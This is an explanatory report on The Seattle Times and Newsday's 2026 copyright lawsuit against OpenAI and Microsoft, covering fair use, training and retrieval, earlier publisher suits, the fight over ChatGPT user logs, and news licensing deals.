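# The Seattle Times and Newsday lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft

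## The lawsuit and the law behind it

On 4 September 2026 the publishers of two American regional newspapers, The Seattle Times Company and Newsday LLC, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan (No. 1:26-cv-07644). OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, sells products that run on the same technology. The publishers' *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft copied the newspapers' articles without permission or payment, both to build the software behind their chatbots and to answer users' questions. The publishers bring seven claims under copyright and trademark law. They want damages, a court order against further copying, and the destruction of the datasets and AI models that incorporate their work. They do not specify an amount of damages, according to Newsday's own report on the filing, Peter D'Auria's *Newsday sues OpenAI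 and Microsoft over copyright infringement* (2026).

### The two newspapers

The Blethen family bought The Seattle Times in 1896 and has owned it for five generations. Newsday, based in Melville, New York, is also privately owned. Both are regional papers that have won national prizes. The Seattle Times won a 2020 Pulitzer Prize for its reporting on the Boeing 737 MAX, and the newspapers' leading example of copying in the suit comes from that coverage. The figures below are those the two newspapers gave the court.

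| | The Seattle Times | Newsday |
|---|---|---|
| First published | 1886 | 1940 |
| Region | Seattle and the Pacific Northwest | Long Island and New York City |
| Pulitzer Prizes | 11 | 19 |
| Digital subscribers | about 108,000 (digital only) | over 60,000 |
| Print | about 100,000 subscribers, counting single-copy buyers | over 65,000 copies daily, over 84,000 on Sundays |
| Monthly website visitors | about 6 million | about 2.1 million |
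| Monthly page views | about 29 million | about 51 million |
| Free reading for non-subscribers | one page view | no Newsday-produced articles |

Both papers have tightened free access to their websites over the years. The Seattle Times introduced a paywall in 2013 that let visitors read 15 pages free, and it has since cut the allowance to one. Newsday began limiting free reading in January 2019 and closed its articles to non-subscribers in August 2022. Their traffic is consistent with this difference. A Newsday visitor opens about 24 pages a month on average and a Seattle Times visitor about five, which suggests that Newsday's audience is largely regular readers, while The Seattle Times still draws many people who come for a single story.

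Subscriptions, advertising and licensing pay for the reporting, but they have not always been enough for The Seattle Times. Since 2011 the company has sold 7.5 acres of land for $80.9 million and put the proceeds into modernising the business. Donors support some of its reporting projects. It has also declined to distribute its articles through Apple News+, Facebook Instant Articles and Google Showcase, giving up short-term income to keep its direct relationship with readers. A chatbot that supplies the substance of an article threatens that strategy, because a reader with a satisfactory answer has less reason to visit the site or subscribe.

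### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019, the year of Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, has run ChatGPT. The newspapers sued both the company and the foundation, along with seven other OpenAI entities.

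A funding round in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion. By 1 December, the company was still seeking up to $20 billion more at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion and expected to list its shares in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). EconoTimes gives no source for those numbers, but The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* describes early talks at a similar valuation of $1.2 trillion or more.

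Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI. By June 2026 it had paid in $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a Polish report on Microsoft's annual filing. OpenAI in turn rents computing power from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and gives Microsoft a share of its revenue. Together these brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, a figure also given in The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) put the amount for the next quarter, to 30 September, at $10 billion. That was about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue and more than the company made from either Xbox or search and advertising.

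The newspapers allege that Microsoft, besides investing in OpenAI, supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, gave OpenAI a copy of the index behind the Bing search engine, and used the resulting models in Bing and its Copilot assistant.

Microsoft and OpenAI were already paying for some of the newspapers' work. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Microsoft's philanthropic arm funds some Seattle Times journalism projects. In 2024 the two companies jointly funded a $10 million AI fellowship run by the Lenfest Institute, and both newspapers were among the first newsrooms to take part. The Seattle Times says it keeps its editorial independence.

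### What the parties said

Alan Fisco, who became chief executive of The Seattle Times in January 2026, told staff that the decision to sue had not been easy and that the paper must defend content "which we spend millions of dollars a year to produce" from use without consent or compensation. Reuters quoted his message in a report that Claims Journal carried as *Seattle Times, Newsday Sue OpenAI, Microsoft, Alleging Copyright Infringement* (2026). Newsday spokesperson Tara Rogers said in a statement to D'Auria that both papers support responsible AI innovation but must protect what they have invested in their content.

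OpenAI's spokesperson did not discuss the suit itself but gave the company's general position that it trains its models on publicly available data and that fair use covers the practice. Microsoft's spokesperson was more conciliatory, saying the company was "surprised by the lawsuit" and always happy to sit down and look for solutions. The spokesperson also praised local journalism in the statement to Reuters and the importance of The Seattle Times to the region in the one to GeekWire. It is unclear whether the parties discussed a licence before the suit. The newspapers told the court that neither company ever sought one, which leaves open whether the newspapers ever offered one.

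A "publicly available" article that anyone can open in a browser is still under copyright, and most Newsday articles have not been open to everyone for years. OpenAI's answer therefore depends legally on its second half, the appeal to fair use.

### What copyright protects in a news article

Copyright in a news article covers its expression, meaning the wording and the way the reporter and editors selected and arranged the material, but not the facts. Once a Seattle Times reporter has established that Boeing's safety analysis of a new flight-control system contained errors, a rival newspaper can report the same thing in its own words without infringing copyright. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a dispute over the listings in a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that the work of gathering facts does not create copyright in them.

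That rule is hard on newspapers, since much of the money spent on an investigation goes into finding things out and comparatively little into phrasing them. Fisco's millions of dollars a year pay for both, but copyright protects only the phrasing and arrangement. A chatbot's answer that gives the findings in new language may lose the paper a reader without infringing its copyright. An answer that repeats whole sentences is much harder to defend. A close paraphrase falls between the two and can infringe if it follows the original's language and structure too faithfully. Courts judge those cases one at a time.

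Copying expression without permission normally infringes, but a defendant can escape liability by proving fair use. US copyright law directs courts to weigh four factors:

1. **Purpose and character of the use.** A court asks whether the copying was commercial and whether it was *transformative*, meaning that it served a purpose or had a character different from the original's.
2. **Nature of the copied work.** Factual writing, which includes most news, gets less protection than fiction or poetry.
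3. **Amount taken.** A court looks at how much of the work the defendant copied, and at whether that portion was the most important part.
4. **Effect on the market.** A court considers the harm to the work's actual or potential market, including the harm that would follow if others did the same.

No single fair use factor is decisive. The second, the nature of the copied work, tends to help a company that has copied news. The newspapers rely mainly on the first, the purpose of the use, and the fourth, its effect on the market. They argue that it is not transformative to copy journalism to build products that compete for the same readers, advertisers and subscription money.

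### Training and retrieval

The newspapers allege copying at two separate points, and a court could find one lawful and the other unlawful. ChatGPT and Copilot run on large language models, which produce text by predicting likely next words. Those predictions depend on a vast set of numerical settings, which are fixed through training. OpenAI runs copies of existing text through the model, the model predicts each next word, and the training software adjusts the settings slightly whenever the prediction is off. Court filings call the first and largest stage of training "pretraining."

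If a user asks ChatGPT what The Seattle Times discovered about the 737 MAX in 2019, the model may answer from its learned parameters alone, without opening the article. If OpenAI copied the article, it did so months or years earlier, during training. The model uses those parameters to generate a likely answer, which is usually a summary in new words and sometimes a mistaken one. A model working this way can't report on an investigation published this morning, because its training data ends at an earlier date.

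The same question can also be answered through retrieval, also known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) or grounding, which OpenAI's filings call Browse. The system around the model turns the question into a search, finds the article in a stored index or on the live web, and copies its text into the model's input along with the question. The model then generates its answer from that text. This process makes a new copy of the article after training is over. It works for articles published that morning and for older ones that were never in the training data, so even if a publisher kept every page out of training, its reporting could still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

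A model can regurgitate text, producing passages that match a source word for word or nearly so, with or without retrieval. With retrieval, the source text is in the model's input. Without it, a long verbatim passage suggests that training fixed that passage in the model's settings. The Seattle Times and Newsday cite such passages, including 88 consecutive words from the Boeing coverage, to argue that a retrievable copy of the work persists inside the model. They say OpenAI and Microsoft describe the settings as abstract statistical relationships. Someone who sees only the answer cannot always tell whether the model used retrieval.

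In both cases, much of the text comes through crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy what they find. OpenAI runs three main ones. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search features, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question calls for live information. A publisher can set rules for each in robots.txt, a file listing the pages that crawlers are asked not to fetch. Newsday's file disallows crawlers from OpenAI and from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies large parts of the web and makes the results available to others.

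Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and a crawler that ignores the file can still copy the site unless something else, such as a paywall, blocks it. The file also can't undo copying that has already happened. The newspapers say that OpenAI did not begin to support robots.txt instructions until August 2023, after it had trained several generations of its models.

### Summary judgment

The newspapers have asked for a jury trial, but a judge may settle the largest questions first through summary judgment. A judge can rule this way, without a trial, only on points where the material facts are not in genuine dispute. If the two sides agree on what OpenAI copied, for example, the judge can decide whether the law permits it. A disputed fact that could change the outcome, such as whether chatbot answers caused a newspaper to lose subscribers, ordinarily goes to trial.

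On the same Friday that The Seattle Times and Newsday sued, other news publishers and OpenAI and Microsoft filed opposing motions for summary judgment, GeekWire reported. Those motions are before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, in a case that combines earlier suits over the same conduct. The two newspapers filed none of the motions, but their prospects depend heavily on how Stein rules on them.

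## Publishers' lawsuits and licences before September 2026

The case before Judge Stein began when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the newspaper was the first major media organisation to challenge ChatGPT's training in court. By September 2026 publishers had brought more than a dozen suits against OpenAI, and more than a dozen other publishers had sold it licences. The Seattle Times and Newsday rely on earlier plaintiffs' allegations in their complaint and on OpenAI's payments to other publishers in their argument about money.

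### The first suits

The New York Times negotiated with OpenAI for nine months before it sued, according to Press Gazette, a British trade publication. OpenAI said the two sides had been close to a partnership to display Times journalism in ChatGPT, with attribution, and that the suit surprised it. The New York Times said its losses were in the billions of dollars but did not give a figure. It also asked the court to order the destruction of every model trained on its articles, a remedy The Seattle Times and Newsday are now also seeking.

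The New York Times had got ChatGPT to reproduce whole paragraphs of its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI replied that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. OpenAI said the person had made tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and fed the chatbot parts of the articles it was supposed to reproduce. It argued that ordinary people do not use ChatGPT that way and could not use it in place of a Times subscription. Every publisher that has since offered reproduced passages as evidence has faced some version of this objection, which is why the parties later fought so hard over records of what ordinary users had typed.

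Three digital outlets, The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI on 28 February 2024 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice, from a work. They relied on the DMCA because US publishers generally need to register a copyright before they can sue for infringement. Print newspapers could register in bulk, but digital publications could not, as Bauder (2024) of the Associated Press explained in *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI*. The outlets asked for at least $2,500 for each use of a story. The Intercept also sued Microsoft, but Raw Story and AlterNet did not because they had a news partnership with the company.

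A judge dismissed Raw Story and AlterNet's DMCA suit and in June 2025 refused to reconsider, according to Law360's *In Re*, a running list of headlines on the litigation. The Intercept's DMCA suit is continuing. The Seattle Times and Newsday are in a stronger position than those three publishers because they register their articles and can therefore claim infringement as well as the removal of copyright information.

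Eight regional dailies owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital, including the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and The Denver Post, sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 30 April 2024. A source told Axios for its report *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* that the papers, unlike The New York Times, had not tried to negotiate before suing. Frank Pine, the executive editor of the Alden subsidiaries that own the papers, argued that the two companies pay for engineers, servers and electricity and should pay for journalism too.

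The Alden papers also complained that chatbots attributed material to them that they had never published. They said ChatGPT had cited nonexistent Denver Post research showing that smoking can cure asthma, and that one chatbot answer had attributed to the Chicago Tribune a recommendation for a baby lounger that the manufacturer had recalled after infant deaths. They said this damaged their reputations, and added a claim for trademark dilution. The Seattle Times and Newsday make the same kind of claim.

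The Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit behind Mother Jones and Reveal, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2024. Its chief executive, Monika Bauerlein, said the companies had never asked permission or offered payment, "unlike other organizations that license our material." Her point was partly legal, because a publisher that already sells licences can show that someone will pay for the kind of use it says a defendant made without paying.

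### One judge for twelve cases

By early 2025 OpenAI faced twelve copyright suits, four in northern California and eight in Manhattan. Book authors filed several of them, and a YouTube creator filed one over the use of video transcripts. OpenAI asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges that can gather related cases from different districts, to move them all to California. Microsoft was content with either place. Nearly all the plaintiffs who responded opposed the move.

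The plaintiffs argued that the cases had too little in common. Authors complained mainly about the use of their books in training, while newspapers also complained about what the chatbots produced, and the DMCA plaintiffs did not allege infringement. The plaintiffs also argued that the judges in California and New York were already coordinating informally and that the work was too far along to reorganise.

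These arguments did not persuade the panel. In the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025), dated 3 April, the judges reasoned that every case would need the same evidence about how OpenAI built and trained its models. A single judge could keep the parties from gathering that evidence twice and avoid contradictory rulings. The panel did not think the work was too advanced, because the lawyers had taken only four depositions and expected to need at least forty more in the authors' cases alone. It chose Manhattan over California because eight of the twelve cases were already there, six of them before Stein.

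OpenAI therefore got consolidation, but in a court it had not asked for. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* (2025) called this a tactical win with risks, because the judge who would hear the cases had already ruled against the company on important points. Having one judge also gave the plaintiffs fewer chances to find a winning argument. The order covers only pretrial proceedings, but these include summary judgment. Stein ruled that same month on which of the news publishers' claims could continue.

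In May 2025 Stein named the lawyers who would lead for the plaintiffs. One of them was Lance Koonce of Klaris Law, as Bloomberg Government's *Judge Picks Firms Arguing Against OpenAI in Consolidated Suit* (2025) reported. Koonce signed the complaint for The Seattle Times and Newsday in September 2026.

### Suits from April 2025 to August 2026

Ziff Davis, a large digital group that publishes CNET, PCMag, IGN and Everyday Health, sued OpenAI in April 2025. Its product reviews and health advice answer the kind of practical questions people ask chatbots. The suit became part of the consolidated case. Ziff Davis is one of the five news plaintiffs whose claims are now before Stein on summary judgment, along with the Times, the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept.

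U.S. News & World Report, best known for ranking universities and hospitals, also sued on 26 November 2025. It alleged that ChatGPT had reproduced its content without credit and attributed false information to it. Nine more Alden newspapers, including the Boston Herald and the Hartford Courant, sued OpenAI and Microsoft at the same time and together sought more than $10 billion.

The reference publishers Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued OpenAI in March 2026 over retrieval as well as training. According to their complaint, as described by Fortune (2026), they had approached OpenAI about a licence in November 2024 and OpenAI had turned them away. In August 2026, WikiHow sued OpenAI over its how-to articles, and the Argentine publisher Editorial Perfil sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Abu-Fadel (2026) noted in *Seattle Times, Newsday sue OpenAI and Microsoft over AI training* that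 Perfil believes it is the first Spanish-language publisher to bring such a case against the two companies. Publishers in Canada, India, Brazil and Denmark had meanwhile started proceedings against OpenAI under their own countries' laws.

The Seattle Times and Newsday also cite the older suits as evidence of intent. They argue that OpenAI and Microsoft have known since December 2023 that publishers objected to unlicensed copying, and that any copying after that was wilful. But OpenAI's treatment of The New York Times does not prove how it treated The Seattle Times or Newsday. At several points the two newspapers allege only that OpenAI probably treated them the way other plaintiffs say it treated them.

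### The fight over ChatGPT conversations

The publishers' case is much stronger if ChatGPT often gives readers the text of news articles, but OpenAI's remark about how ordinary people use the product looks right if this almost never happens. The best evidence of how often it happens is the log of users' conversations, which only OpenAI has.

The publishers asked for the relevant logs in May 2024. OpenAI answered that it compresses old conversations and stores them offline, so it must decompress them before their text can be searched. The parties agreed to use a sample and then negotiated its size. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. In August 2025 they chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list that showed limited details, such as dates, but not the text.

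The publishers first told the court in January 2025 that OpenAI was deleting some logs, according to *Order* (2025) by Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case. Wang directed OpenAI to preserve the logs, and in June Stein refused to overturn that instruction.

The two sides had also not settled how much of the sample OpenAI would hand over. OpenAI expected to search it for passages from the publishers' work and produce only the matches, while the publishers wanted all of it. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs after removing details that identified users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported her view that OpenAI had not explained why the existing protections for confidential evidence were inadequate.

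OpenAI appealed to Stein. OpenAI (2025) told him that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters and ask about their immigration status, and that such conversations can remain private even after someone deletes the names. It also accused Wang of inconsistency, since she had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's conversations with OpenAI's models. It cited an estimate, which it attributed to the publishers and their expert, that only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of ChatGPT conversations have any particular bearing on the publishers' works.

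At that rate, a sample of 20 million conversations would contain between 200 and 1,200 relevant ones. OpenAI meant this number to sound small, but it also told the court that ChatGPT handles hundreds of millions of conversations a month, which at the same rate would include thousands of relevant ones.

Wang answered that the conversations that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. The publishers wrote to her that the privacy concern was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

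Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). He also upheld her rejection of OpenAI's plan to search the logs first and produce only the matches (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

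In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to block the regurgitation of books and news articles. These logs are potentially more revealing because no such filter limited what users could see. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the same order covered parts of a journal kept by OpenAI's president.

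### The sanctions motion

The publishers had already asked Wang to hold OpenAI in contempt, alleging that it had compressed tens of billions of logs on 24 occasions since the Times sued, MediaPost reported. In March Wang put off deciding a request for sanctions. On 9 July 2026 the five news plaintiffs filed a much larger motion, accusing OpenAI of misleading the court for two years.

The central allegation is that OpenAI said it could not search its own records when it could. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it had no efficient way to search its training data. The court therefore had the publishers' lawyers do the searching, on OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco. In May 2025 an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, swore that searching a large set of conversations would require a custom-built system. Wang later found that Monaco had come to his first deposition badly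 prepared and ordered a second, held in April 2026. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), he admitted at the second deposition that OpenAI had already searched both its training data and its logs for the publishers' work, and had started doing so before the Times sued.

The public version of the motion redacts most of Monaco's testimony, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is as damaging as the publishers say. That may depend largely on which logs OpenAI had searched, since it could have searched one set of recent logs and still truthfully said that it cannot search billions of compressed ones.

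In the motion, the publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, in some cases after the court had ordered it to preserve them. They say OpenAI replaced millions of the conversations they had chosen for the sample, then blacked out so much of the rest that the logs were unusable.

They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to make it pay the legal and expert fees they paid in pursuing the evidence. They also want a finding that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use of their work in ChatGPT's answers, including regurgitation. OpenAI would be unable to dispute that finding, and the judge would tell the jury it was binding.

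Such a finding would help the publishers far more than the fees, because they would no longer have to prove a fact at the centre of the case. It would not help The Seattle Times and Newsday in the same way, because the motion concerns only the five news plaintiffs' articles and asks for nothing against Microsoft, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) pointed out.

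OpenAI denies all the allegations. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri called them "blatantly false" and said the Times was persisting in an attack on users' privacy as its case weakened, according to O'Brien and Noveck's Associated Press article *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026). The court then dismissed some claims in the Times and Ziff Davis suits on 6 August, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

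In its formal reply that month, OpenAI said the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case." MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) also quoted OpenAI's claim that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. According to the summary in Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI argued that the conduct at issue was routine in heavily fought litigation.

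The "end run" argument has some force because the publishers went to court to get all 20 million conversations and now want to stop OpenAI from using them. They say OpenAI's deletions and substitutions made the sample unrepresentative, and a judge can check that claim. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a ruling.

The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, including a separate suit against the AI search company Perplexity, O'Brien and Noveck reported. Few regional newspapers could afford that alone, so The Seattle Times and Newsday had a practical reason to let others sue first, although they have not said that this was why they waited.

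### Licences with OpenAI

OpenAI began buying rights to news before any news publisher had sued it. It signed its first agreement, with the Associated Press, in July 2023, five months before The New York Times sued. The table lists the main deals as Press Gazette describes them.

| Date | Publisher | Announced use of the journalism |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press | Training on the text archive back to 1985 |
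| December 2023 | Axel Springer (Politico, Business Insider, Bild) | Training, and summaries in ChatGPT with links, including of paywalled articles |
| March 2024 | Le Monde and Prisa Media (El País) | Training, and summaries with links |
| April 2024 | Financial Times | Current articles and archive, probably for both answers and training |
| May 2024 | Dotdash Meredith (People, Investopedia) | Training, and current content and links in answers |
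| May 2024 | News Corp (The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London) | Use in OpenAI's models |
| August 2024 | Condé Nast (Vogue, Wired) | Display in ChatGPT and OpenAI's search product |
| October 2024 | Hearst (more than 20 magazines, 40 newspapers) | Content in answers, with citations and links |
| January 2025 | Axios | Content in answers, with links |
| February 2025 | The Guardian | Short summaries and extracts, with credit |
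| April 2025 | The Washington Post | Summaries, quotations and links in search answers |

Several of the early announcements mention training, while the later ones in the table describe showing journalism to ChatGPT users and don't mention training. The contracts are private and may cover more than the announcements do, but the change matters to the newspapers' case because payments for displaying current articles are better evidence of a market for retrieval than of a market for training data.

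Along with money, publishers often get links that may send readers back to them, and many get OpenAI's technology for their own products. Axios used its deal to open four local newsrooms.

Licence prices vary widely. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. News Corp's five-year deal was worth more than $250 million, or at least $50 million a year, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. The British magazine publisher Future told investors that its agreement was "not financially material."

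Other technology companies have agreed to pay similar sums. Amazon pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, and Meta agreed in March 2026 to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years. The New York Times licenses its content to one AI company while suing another, a pattern the Columbia Journalism Review has also noted.

Whether a publisher gets an offer seems to depend on its size. A source told the Reuters Institute, for its report on publishers' choice between signing and suing, that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. OpenAI has signed more than one in the United States, but the regional papers in the table got their deals through a chain, Hearst. Independent newspapers such as The Seattle Times and Newsday have less to bargain with. Microsoft has been building a marketplace that pays publishers each time an AI product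 uses their content, which might suit smaller publishers better.

The Seattle Times and Newsday argue that the deals amount to an admission by OpenAI that it needs a licence. This overstates what the deals show, because a company can believe that the law is on its side and still pay to avoid a lawsuit or to get reliable access to paywalled articles. The deals are better evidence that publishers can sell what OpenAI took from these two newspapers without paying.

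### The $300 million figure

To show what such rights are worth, the two newspapers say that the disclosed terms of "just three" agreements put OpenAI's payments at more than $300 million. They attribute the figure to public reports but do not identify the three deals. The nearest footnote cites a TechCrunch article about the Times's licence with Amazon, not OpenAI.

The $300 million is plausible as the combined value of the three contracts over their full terms. News Corp's agreement must account for most of it, since $250 million from that deal would leave only about $50 million for the other two. But the newspapers are probably wrong to say that OpenAI "has paid" that much. News Corp signed for five years in May 2024, and less than half of that time had passed by September 2026.

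### Grants to The Seattle Times and Newsday

Both plaintiffs joined the first round of the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowship in October 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced that it and Microsoft were each contributing $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in software credits. Each newsroom received some of the credits and a grant to hire an AI specialist for two years.

Newsday planned tools to summarise public data for its reporters and readers, and for businesses as a marketing service. The Seattle Times chose to work on advertising sales, including training for its sales staff and analysis of sales figures. The programme later grew to eleven newsrooms, and The Lenfest Institute's *Lenfest AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program* page lists both papers as members.

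The grants were not content licences. OpenAI did not mention any right to train on the newspapers' articles or show them to users in its announcement, and neither it nor Microsoft has publicly suggested that the grants included one. The grants may help explain why Microsoft said it was surprised by the lawsuit.

In February 2025, Newsday joined thirteen other publishers in suing Cohere, a Canadian AI company, over training on their work and copying live articles. By June it had signed a licensing deal with ProRata, a start-up whose search engine answers only from licensed material. ProRata promises publishers half of the revenue.

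## What the complaint says was copied

The Seattle Times and Newsday allege copying at four stages. They say crawlers took articles from their websites, OpenAI and Microsoft stored the articles in datasets, OpenAI trained its models on those datasets, and the finished products now give users parts of the articles. Public documents support some of this, mostly for The Seattle Times and for models that OpenAI had built by 2020. The newspapers plead much of the rest "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not know first-hand.

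Federal courts accept such allegations early in a case if they are plausible, particularly when the other side holds the evidence, and here OpenAI holds nearly all of it. The company described the training data for its early models in some detail, but the newspapers say that since GPT-4, released in 2023, it has refused to disclose the contents, size or origin of its datasets. To confirm their suspicions about newer models, the newspapers will probably need to inspect OpenAI's records, as lawyers for the other publishers have already done in San Francisco.

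### From website to dataset

The newspapers believe that OpenAI and Microsoft scraped both websites for years, or had others do it, and bypassed the paywalls. They give no dates or page counts. They may have their own evidence, because web servers normally record visiting crawlers. Those records would be less useful for scraping before August 2023, because OpenAI did not disclose which bots it used then.

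Much more is publicly known about WebText, the dataset OpenAI built for its 2019 model GPT-2. OpenAI collected 45 million links from Reddit posts that had at least three points of approval from users, then copied the text of the linked pages. It also published a list of the top 1,000 web domains in the dataset, and seattletimes.com ranked 221st. The list shows that OpenAI copied pages from The Seattle Times to train a model. The newspapers cite no ranking for Newsday.

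The ranking does not identify individual articles, but the infringement claim covers specific registered works. The Seattle Times and Newsday say they believe OpenAI and Microsoft copied every one of those works. WebText alone could hardly prove that, since it included an article only if someone had posted it on Reddit and a few other people had liked the post.

Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, is a more likely route for the rest. The newspapers allege only on information and belief that OpenAI trained on it. They were more cautious than they needed to be, because OpenAI's own paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports using it for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from crawls made between 2016 and 2019 down to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 per cent.

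The filter favoured pages that resembled high-quality reference texts, so newspaper articles were probably more likely than most pages to pass. OpenAI has not published a list of the pages that passed. Most of those crawls took place before Newsday began limiting free reading in January 2019, so a crawler could have copied many Newsday articles without getting past a paywall.

The newspapers also believe that OpenAI kept Common Crawl's original files, which preserve each web page in full. If it did, OpenAI would hold complete copies of articles as well as the text it fed to its models.

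The allegation about Bing has the least public evidence behind it. The newspapers believe that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of its search index and built special crawlers for it, but they cite no document as evidence. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could carry on because "we have the data, we have everything". That suggests Microsoft had access to OpenAI's data, but it doesn't show that OpenAI received Microsoft's search index. Microsoft's role in supplying computers is better established, since Brown and colleagues wrote that they trained GPT-3 on a cluster Microsoft provided.

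### How heavily OpenAI sampled WebText2

For GPT-3, OpenAI expanded WebText into WebText2 by collecting links over a longer period, then combined WebText2 with four other datasets. The figures below are from Brown and colleagues. A token is a word or part of a word, and a pass is one complete run through a dataset during training.

| Dataset | Tokens | Share of all tokens | Share of the training mix | Passes |
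|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

WebText2 held 19 billion of the 499 billion tokens, or 3.8 per cent, but supplied 22 per cent of the text used to train GPT-3. Those shares imply that OpenAI sampled WebText2 nearly six times as heavily as its size implies. The reported 2.9 passes through the dataset imply a little under five times. The estimates differ because 22 per cent of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would be about 3.5 passes through WebText2.

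OpenAI did this on purpose. Brown and colleagues said they sampled the datasets they considered better more often, and accepted "a small amount of overfitting" in return. Overfitting means a model learns its training examples too closely, and repeated passes also make it more likely to memorise text. The newspapers could use that admission to argue that OpenAI knowingly risked regurgitation, although the researchers were writing about model quality, not copyright.

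The Seattle Times and Newsday believe that the higher-quality sources OpenAI sampled more often included major metropolitan newspapers. How heavily OpenAI sampled either paper can't be determined from the GPT-3 figures, because OpenAI set weights for whole datasets, not individual websites. A newspaper article in WebText2 got the same weight as a hobby blog there, while an article from the same newspaper that came in through Common Crawl got much less.

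How often GPT-3 trained on a newspaper's articles depends on how they were split between WebText2 and Common Crawl. Suppose the training data contained 100 Seattle Times articles of equal length, five from WebText2 and 95 from Common Crawl. OpenAI would have run each through the model 0.56 times on average, slightly below the average of 0.60 for the whole mix. If 50 had come from each dataset, the average would have been 1.67. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real split. The rank of 221st does not help much, because it comes from the original WebText, not WebText2.

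These figures also describe a single model from 2020. The newspapers are suing over several dozen models, up to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI has not published a comparable table for the recent ones.

### The Boeing passage

The Seattle Times and Newsday say that tests of ChatGPT confirm that it reproduces their journalism. They add, on information and belief, that in many instances the models returned substantial passages when given only an article's headline, publication date and web address. The phrase "on information and belief" is odd here, since whoever ran the tests should know the results.

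The newspapers' best example comes from The Seattle Times' prize-winning coverage of the Boeing 737 MAX. Given a prompt that included an article's headline and web address, a model reproduced 88 consecutive words from the article. The model or the system around it must have had the text, because a match that long can't be explained by coincidence or by a shortage of ways to state the facts.

The newspapers argue that the words came from training because the tester had not supplied them. But ChatGPT could also have found the article through a web search, and a headline and web address would be enough for that. Just before the example, the newspapers explain that retrieval can reproduce an article that was never in the training data. The text of the complaint does not name the model or say whether web search was off.

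If search was off, the passage is good evidence that the model had memorised part of the article. That would support the newspapers' argument that the model still contains a copy, which is also their best reason for asking the court to destroy the model. If search was on, the passage would not be evidence about training, but it would show that ChatGPT copied the article when answering a question, which the newspapers could use for their retrieval claim.

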